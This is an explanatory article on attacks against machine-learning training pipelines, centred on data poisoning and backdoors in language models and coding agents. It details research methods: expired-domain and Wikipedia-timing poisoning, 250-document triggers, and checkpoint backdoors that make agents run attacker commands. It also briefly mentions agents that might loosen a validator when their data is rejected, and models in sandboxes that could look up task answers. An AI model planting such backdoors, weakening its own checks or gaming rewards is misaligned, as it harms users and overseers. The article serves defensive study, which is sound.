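# Security risks in machine learning training pipelines and the frameworks for managing them

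## How a model is trained and where an attacker can interfere

The security of machine learning training pipelines is a branch of computer security concerned with protecting the process that turns raw data into a finished model. An attacker could corrupt that process, steal its results or stop it. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model reproduces the patterns in its training data. The training pipeline consists of data collection, the training itself, and the software, machines and people involved. Anyone who can change one of these may be able to change what the model does.

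Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. Today's language models learn from trillions of words written by strangers, so attackers have far more places to insert poisoned data.

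Developers of large models seldom publish how they made them. K2-Horizon, a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the data, machines and training in enough detail to show who could have had access to each part of the process. The largest model, with about 375 billion weights, is a good example to follow from start to finish.

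### Collecting the data

The model's first stage of training used about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much of the text came from crawls (bulk copies of the public web) and from sites such as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Hacker News. So the first people who can influence the model are those who can publish or edit a web page. They need no password and no contact with the developer.

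The K2 team filtered this material by removing duplicates and personal information and by using three automatic classifiers to score 7.75 billion web documents for quality. Each document's final score was the highest of the three, so an attacker would need a high score from only one classifier. Such classifiers give high scores to text that looks educational or useful, so a well-written page with a planted falsehood could score very well.

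Other AI models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data. The team left most of this text unverified, without comparing mathematical solutions with reference answers or running the generated code. It argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that the few wrong ones are ordinary noise. That seems right for accidental errors, which have no consistent effect on the model, but the argument is weaker against an attacker, whose errors would all push the model toward the same behavior.

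The makers of those upstream models therefore have some influence on the new one, even without meaning to. In one batch of the team's synthetic data, the models that generated the text referred to a "desired oververbosity" level in 9.2% of examples, though nobody had asked for one. The team noticed and now rejects such examples, but a subtler pattern would have been harder to spot.

### Pretraining and the cluster

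*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the previous phase's weights. In pretraining, which comes first and uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, comes last and shapes how the model behaves, often with a dataset orders of magnitude smaller. Many developers now add a middle phase between the two, which used another 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model. Because the weights carry over, damage from an early phase can persist in the final model.

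The K2-Horizon team trained its model on a shared cluster of servers with eight Nvidia H200 processors each. System administrators can reach nearly everything on such a cluster, and access rules have to keep other users out. The team wrote its own training code, but that code depends on outside packages such as PyTorch. A package maintainer who releases a malicious update can run code on any machine that runs the updated package.

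The system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, about every 250 steps. A scheduled job then copied checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service, so the model's security also depended on the cloud provider and everyone with a key to the storage account. Read access is enough to steal the model. Write access to the checkpoints on the cluster could be worse, because training resumes from them when something goes wrong. The largest model went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pretraining.

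### Fine-tuning and release

For the later phases, the team drew on about 21 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. It kept accepted requests that changed between one and fifteen files and had descriptions longer than ten characters. None of the listed criteria concerns who wrote or accepted the change, so a change could perhaps qualify even if its author approved it in their own project.

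Another 16.6 million examples came from 30 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload data and models. The only author cited for one of these datasets, which supplied about 900,000 accepted examples, is what looks like a username. Every example had to pass an automatic validator, but it checks structure and format, so a false or malicious example in the right format passes.

AI coding agents did much of the conversion work, so they are a kind of insider. The team worried that an agent whose dataset was rejected would loosen the validator's rules, so the validator's file opens with a notice that the rules may change only if the user types a secret word. This safeguard depends on the agent reading and obeying the notice.

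Many developers also pay people for fine-tuning data. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach and grade models, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports. Mercor puts its workforce at about 30,000 professionals a week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about one of them. After accepting a background check and monitoring software on her computer, she joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, without being told whose model the work was for.

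*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers, so one intermediary supplies several competing labs. The article also mentions a supply chain attack in March 2026, after which Meta suspended its work with Mercor. A supply chain attack reaches its target through a supplier's software, data, model or service.

K2-Horizon's fine-tuning included reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The attempts ran in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, on Amazon's cloud. The team gave the sandboxes an access token so they could make more requests to GitHub. The token also accidentally gave them access to the team's private repositories, where the models could look up the solutions to their tasks. No attacker was involved, but anyone who had gained control of a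 sandbox would have had the same access.

K2-Horizon's developers publish the finished weights, which fill 758 gigabytes, so they have to worry about alteration but hardly at all about theft. A company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret has to worry about both. Its employees are best placed to steal or alter the weights, because researchers and engineers routinely read and write data, code and checkpoints.

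Sorting attackers by what they can reach is more useful than sorting them by who they are. A web publisher can only add text. Contractors and dataset suppliers can shape examples that the developer has chosen to trust, and a package maintainer can run code. A cloud provider or an employee may be able to rewrite the weights. Attackers can also steal this access, so a criminal or a foreign intelligence service with an engineer's password can do whatever the engineer can.

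### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it damages, and all three apply to training. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot obtain the weights, training data or code. Integrity means that nobody has altered them without permission, so the model behaves as its developers intended. Availability means that training finishes and people can use the result. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most security documents write "confidentiality", and they use it for stolen weights as well as leaked personal data.

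A lapse of confidentiality can also harm integrity. The lapse involving K2-Horizon's GitHub token probably did, because a model that can look up the answers may earn rewards without learning the skill. Attacks on availability might be mistaken for accidents, because large training runs are unstable anyway. During pretraining, the largest K2 model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training failed repeatedly at nearly the same step until the run was rolled back several thousand steps.

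### Why tampering with a model is hard to notice

A reviewer can check a program by reading each line of source code that changed since the last version, although reviewers can miss things. A model, however, consists of billions of numbers, none of which can be read as an instruction such as "if this phrase appears, do that". Comparing two checkpoints does not isolate a malicious change either, because training changes so many numbers at every step.

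Testing is the obvious substitute, and standard accuracy measures usually expose an attack that ruins a model across the board, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. It is much harder to detect a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a word, phrase, pattern or situation. Without the trigger the model can behave normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle, because a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data without further assumptions about the attack.

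Developers watch coarse signals during training. The K2 team's automatic monitor tracks only the training loss. During the middle phase of training a smaller *K2-Horizon* model, the score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points and recovered by the next evaluation, with no corresponding spike in the loss. The drop was apparently an ordinary fluctuation, but a measure that misses a change that large is unlikely to detect behaviour triggered by one rare phrase.

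Developers can use cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints of files, to detect changes to a checkpoint after they store it, but not to check whether its training data was clean. For that they need provenance, a record of where the data, code or model came from and what people did to it. Even a complete record only helps if the sources are trustworthy.

### NIST's taxonomy of training-time attacks

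NIST's survey, AI 100-2 E2025, defines common terms for these attacks. It also covers attacks on finished models, such as prompts that trick a chatbot. Six terms cover the training-time attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Degrades the whole model | Spammers fill junk mail with words from ordinary mail, and the filter that learns from it starts to block ordinary mail |
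| Targeted poisoning | Changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs | Planted samples teach a malware detector to pass one particular file |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants behaviour that a trigger activates | Researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them; the classifier then misread any image with the patch |
| Clean-label poisoning | Poisons examples without control over their labels | An attacker submits crafted files to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus software assigns the labels |
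| Model poisoning | Changes the weights directly | One compromised device sends a malicious update to a model that many devices train together |
| Supply chain attack | Corrupts something that other developers build on | An attacker publishes a pretrained model with a backdoor and waits for others to fine-tune it |

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning differ in their aim. "Clean-label" describes a limit on the attacker, and "supply chain" describes the attacker's route. A single attack can be a backdoor, a case of model poisoning and a supply chain attack at once.

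The clean-label category fits language models poorly, and NIST lists it only for systems that classify or predict. In pretraining, as the K2 team puts it, each token is the label for the text before it. Anyone who writes a web page therefore also writes its labels, which many attackers on older systems could not do.

Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, since it requires control over the training process, but they also warn that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets behind large models. The warning looks like the better guide to language models, especially since researchers have planted backdoors in models of several sizes with only 250 poisoned documents. The survey's documented cases of poisoning are the Tay chatbot, which Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users, and attacks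 on Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from new public input after release.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

A data poisoner cannot set the weights. The poisoner chooses data, and the developer's training algorithm does the rest. In symbols:

$$\max_{D_p}\; G\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(D_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\, D_c\cup D_p) \quad\text{and}\quad |D_p|\le k$$

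Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned data, and $\theta$ the model's weights. The middle part describes the developer, who trains on both sets of data and gets the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the loss $L$. The left part describes the attacker, who looks for the poisoned data that makes the resulting model score highest on the attacker's goal, $G$. The last part limits the attacker to at most $k$ poisoned examples.

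The attacks differ in $G$. For availability poisoning, $G$ is the model's error on ordinary inputs. For targeted poisoning, it is success on the few inputs the attacker cares about. For a backdoor, $G$ rewards the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and normal behaviour when it is absent. Clean-label attackers and attackers whose poison must pass the developer's filters face extra restrictions on what they can put in $D_p$.

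Specialists call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. An exact solution would require a full training run for every candidate set of poison, which for a model like K2-Horizon means trillions of tokens each time. Attackers instead take shortcuts, such as crafting poison against a smaller substitute model and hoping it carries over to the real one, or repeating the trigger next to the behaviour they want. Someone with write access to the checkpoints can skip the inner problem and choose $\theta$ directly, so an engineer's stolen password can be more useful to an attacker than a thousand poisoned web pages.

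### Five kinds of document

Organisations that want to manage these risks can consult many official documents, which differ widely in how binding they are. A taxonomy such as NIST AI 100-2 names and sorts attacks. It also describes possible defences, but its front matter states that its guidance is voluntary and does not have the force of law. A voluntary risk framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, gives an organisation a method for finding and ranking its own risks and lets it decide which to accept.

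A control catalogue is more concrete because it lists specific safeguards, called controls, for an organisation to choose from. One example is a rule that two people must approve a change. NIST's general catalogue is SP 800-53, which the agency is adapting to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls for one kind of system.

A certifiable management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation must run its processes, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate covers only those processes, so a certified company can still ship a poisoned model. Law, such as the European Union's AI Act, is the only one of the five that binds companies by itself, with penalties for non-compliance. The others can become binding when a customer writes a standard into a contract or a government requires its agencies to follow a catalogue.

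## Poisoned web pages in pretraining data

Web publishers can only put something online and hope that a developer collects it. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning had assumed that the attacker's data would be collected. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways an attacker could make sure of it.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

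The first way exploits datasets of captioned images, such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million. Because of cost, privacy and copyright concerns, the publishers release a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, and each user downloads the pictures. An address may no longer lead to the picture the publishers saw. Domains expire unless their owners renew them, and anyone can then buy an expired domain and serve new pictures from every address on it.

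Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. Many of these domains were for sale, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60. New datasets had the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

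To test such an attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. When they searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks, the closest match was a domain squatter showing advertisements.

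The second way is to time false edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a false edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before moderators removed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These are theoretical upper limits, since Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made that many bad edits.

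Some maintainers responded by publishing SHA-256 hashes, which six image datasets now include. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. Hashes only help if the download tool checks them, and most download scripts ignored the ones that PubFig and another old dataset already had. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

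For Wikipedia, the paper proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would remove a malicious edit before the article was copied in about 90% of cases. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

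### How many documents a backdoor needs

Getting a few pages into a dataset helps an attacker only if that few can affect the model. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, and one earlier pretraining experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, ran the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

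The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found used computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

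The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without any fine-tuning. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token was on average as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely ones. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a level at which the text is noticeably degraded.

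The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be about nine million documents.

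When an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same while developers collect text from more and more places, any of which could supply the poison. If it needed a constant share of the training data instead, each new generation of models would be safer than the last, because the attacker would have to write more. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker, because it hardly ever occurs in clean text, so more clean text does little to weaken the association.

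The earlier results might have been specific to gibberish, so the team also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained poison and how much each of those contained. (A batch is the set of examples a model processes before each weight update.) The attack again had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

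Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour. This gives developers little protection, since poisoned examples scattered across the web would seldom end up in the same batch. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. The team tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. Most of this extra training lasted no more than a few thousand steps, compared with about 142,000 in Pythia's full run, so the backdoor might weaken much more if all the poisoned data came early in a full run.

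The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the attacker would need access to the chosen examples, as a contractor might have. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave the same result. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

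### Does this apply to frontier models?

The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 30 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments, and its pretraining data was nearly 60 times as large. The trend was flat across a twentyfold range, so there is decent reason to expect it to continue, but nobody has published a test at K2-Horizon's scale. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also objects that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data and might need less poison. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning.

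Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them a full course of clean fine-tuning and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer.

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of symbols. The backdoor counted as working on a prompt if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor worked less often in smaller models, on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest and 51.9% in the middle one. The poisoned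 models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

This makes pretraining poison look more dangerous than the gibberish experiments did, but it took 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in those experiments. When Hu and colleagues cut the dose to 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, down from 20% for the same model at the full dose. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the exact numbers mean little. They did not test low doses with the file-path trigger, which was much stronger, so a few thousand documents might do more damage than these runs suggest.

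Fine-tuning seems to remove other kinds of poison quite well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this 19-point difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

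Larger models retained the poison better in one study and worse in the other, possibly because the studies tested different behaviours. A preference between companies can show up in any conversation about them, where fine-tuning might shift it, while a backdoor stays dormant throughout fine-tuning unless the trigger appears. The two studies also used model sizes that barely overlap, and all the models were small. Neither team tested how the middle phase of training affects poison.

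There is also the question of whether the poison would reach the model at all. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker's pages have to get past a crawler and the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for a poisoned comment on somebody else's website. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of those pages:

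$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. But comparing this with the 250-document result makes the attack look easier than it is. The comments in Graf's study averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about a thirtieth as much text as Souly's documents. The estimate also ignores spam protection on the websites, and AI companies may filter their data more strictly than Dolma 3's creators did.

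A simple backdoor in a frontier model would probably not need vastly more than a few hundred poisoned documents, if they got through the filters. The evidence that so few could plant a harmful behaviour that survives fine-tuning is much weaker.

### Medical misinformation

Some poisoning attacks need no trigger, because the attacker only wants the model to repeat something false. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset. The researchers replaced only 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors. That is about six times the share of poison in Souly's largest model.

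The poisoned models matched clean ones on the public tests that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would have had no warning that it was poisoned.

Topics that appear rarely in pretraining data are probably easier to poison. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists how often medical terms appear in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Fewer true statements would contradict a false claim about an obscure drug.

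Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so these figures imply that about one alarm in five was false. The safeguard checks only the model's answers, so the model itself remains poisoned, and it can only check claims in fields that have such a database.

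### Activists who poison the web

Some people now try to poison training data as a form of protest. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will follow them and collect bad data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes this data as a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The group wants to damage machine intelligence, which it considers a threat to humanity. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies.

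According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project drew inspiration from research on how practical data poisoning is and how little poisoned data it takes. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse at everything, but that research supports a narrower attack. A few hundred documents can teach a model a chosen response to one rare trigger while leaving its ordinary behaviour intact.

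For general damage, the share of poison does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

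The simplest theory predicts $a=2$. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss is flat near the best weights, so it grows only with the square of that distance. A hundredth of the poison would then do a ten-thousandth of the damage. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, so some part of this theory is wrong. Halder and colleagues suspect the cause is that much of what a model needs to know comes from rare examples, and learning from them necessarily leaves the model open to rare poison.

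They worked this out exactly for a simple statistical model, in which a number $q$ describes how common extreme examples are. The exponent is $2-2/q$ if data is plentiful compared with the number of quantities to learn, and $q/(q+2)$ otherwise. With $q=4$, cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a thousandth in the first case and to about 1/22 in the second. That language models follow the same mathematics is a conjecture. In every version, more clean data dilutes the damage, so Poison Fountain would have to keep growing along with the datasets. Even 0.1% of K2-Horizon's pretraining data would be 15 billion tokens, after filtering.

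The movement's best-known success probably did not involve training. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has attracted 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, its posts caused the search engine DuckDuckGo to display an AI summary with the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Such summaries generally draw on live search results, and the false answer disappeared after a while, which would be unlikely if the claim had been in the model's weights.

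*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, describes a similar case. A journalist published a page of lies about his talent for eating hot dogs, and less than 24 hours later leading chatbots were repeating them. Despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up rather than learned the claims in training, because no developer pretrains and releases a large model in a day. Such tricks can mislead users, but only while the page appears in search results.

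Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. It also reported catching about 25,000 fake posts and comments with improved detection. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard targets because their makers filter and review their data. Systems for hospitals or banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks, so activists could harm people they have no quarrel with. None of this coverage includes a measurement of damage to a trained model.

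### Defences and what they miss

Developers mostly rely on quality filters, which stop a lot of poison by accident. In the Dolma 3 test, the filters removed 94.5% of pages with a poisoned comment and 92.8% of pages with their natural comments, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The filters score whole pages, so a good article raises the score of a page that contains a short poisoned comment.

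A poison filter would have to be nearly perfect. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and the filter catches 90%, the attacker can publish 2,500. Poison can also be hard to recognize, and the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary technical writing. Souly and colleagues cite an even harder case, in which researchers taught a model a secret response without including that response in the training data.

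In Graf and colleagues' test, deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, did not affect whether poisoned comments survived, because two articles with the same comment underneath are still different documents. A developer could look for repeated passages instead, but an attacker can reword the comments.

Many developers also have AI models rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. A good rewriting model preserves what a page says, including any false claims. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

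File hashes give complete protection against the expired-domain attack, but they also reject many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million pictures with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, mostly because of harmless changes such as resizing. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes. No hash helps if the page was already poisoned when the publishers compiled the list, and a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with.

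The remaining defense is to limit sources. A developer could use only trusted sites, but Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, so a strict rule would leave very little data. Trusted sites can also carry poison, as the Wikipedia attack showed. Graf and colleagues suggest narrower measures: strip out comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page over time to spot suspicious additions. These would help against poisoned comments, but not against an attacker who owns the site.

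Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim or caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would also lose true information that few people have written down, such as facts about rare drugs. All of these measures target content that an attacker has added. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion, in which an attacker gets true documents removed from the data.

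## Poisoned data and checkpoints in fine-tuning

Most organisations that train models start with one that someone else pretrained and fine-tune it on data they wrote, bought or downloaded. An attacker may have poisoned either the data or the pretrained model.

Fine-tuning data is easier to poison than pretraining data. A fine-tuning dataset might have only 10,000 examples, so ten bad ones make up 0.1% of it. Poisoning the same share of a large model's pretraining data would take billions of tokens. An attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public site only has to persuade a developer to download it, rather than get it past a web crawler. Fine-tuning examples also show the model exactly how to behave, and little or no later training follows to weaken what it learns.

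So far, the evidence for poisoning comes from experiments. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an article by a vendor of code-security tools, found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Because tampering is so hard to notice, a poisoned model could still be in wide use undetected.

### Coding agents that work for an attacker

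A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands. Unlike a poisoned chatbot, which can only produce bad text, a poisoned agent can act with its user's permissions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoor can affect an agent's plans, stored memory and the commands it runs, and can make it leak data.

Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, studied this threat in November 2026. Their paper, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), considers the datasets and checkpoints that developers download for post-training. Poison in either can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker's code runs on somebody else's machine.

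Poisoning a checkpoint gives the attacker more control than poisoning a dataset. The attacker trains the checkpoint and can keep adjusting it until the backdoor works before publishing it. When the attacker poisons a dataset instead, the victim does the training, so the attacker has to guess which model the victim will use and how much clean data will be mixed with the poison.

In 2025, researchers tested dataset poisoning on agents that learn from recordings of other agents browsing the web and using tools. When 2% of the recordings were poisoned, the trained agent leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. The attack also worked when attackers had no access to the dataset and instead planted instructions in web pages that the agents visited while making the recordings. Two models meant to block harmful actions and a defence that inspects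 the weights all failed to stop the leaks.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in coding agents that reason before they act. Its training has two phases: the model first learns from about 2,400 coding tasks that another model solved correctly, and then practises on 100 to 200 tasks with reinforcement learning. The tests run in three agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and use two measures:

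$$\text{emit rate}=\frac{\text{triggered trials with the malicious action}}{\text{all triggered trials}}$$

$$\text{false-trigger rate}=\frac{\text{untriggered trials with the malicious action}}{\text{all untriggered trials}}$$

The emit rate counts every attempt, including malformed commands that do nothing, so it can overstate the damage. The false-trigger rate matters just as much to an attacker, because a backdoor that activates at random will soon be noticed.

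In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE planted backdoors in five open-weight models. The models inserted potentially malicious code every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task AISLE tried. One person set up the whole experiment, and each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on one graphics processor. Because the trigger was an ordinary coding task, an attacker would not have to get an unusual phrase into the model's input. The code would still have to get past the kernel's human reviewers, which the experiment did not test.

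Attackers may not need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could do so in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network, though AI agents can detect such edits. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities asked AI agents to edit five small models that read images and text. Each backdoor cost under $30, and the best ones worked every time. Some edits changed only 0.0003% of the weights.

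### Why people download altered models

An attacker still needs somebody to use the poisoned checkpoint, but people routinely download altered models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing such a model's weights with the original's does little to reveal poisoning, because the weights are supposed to be different.

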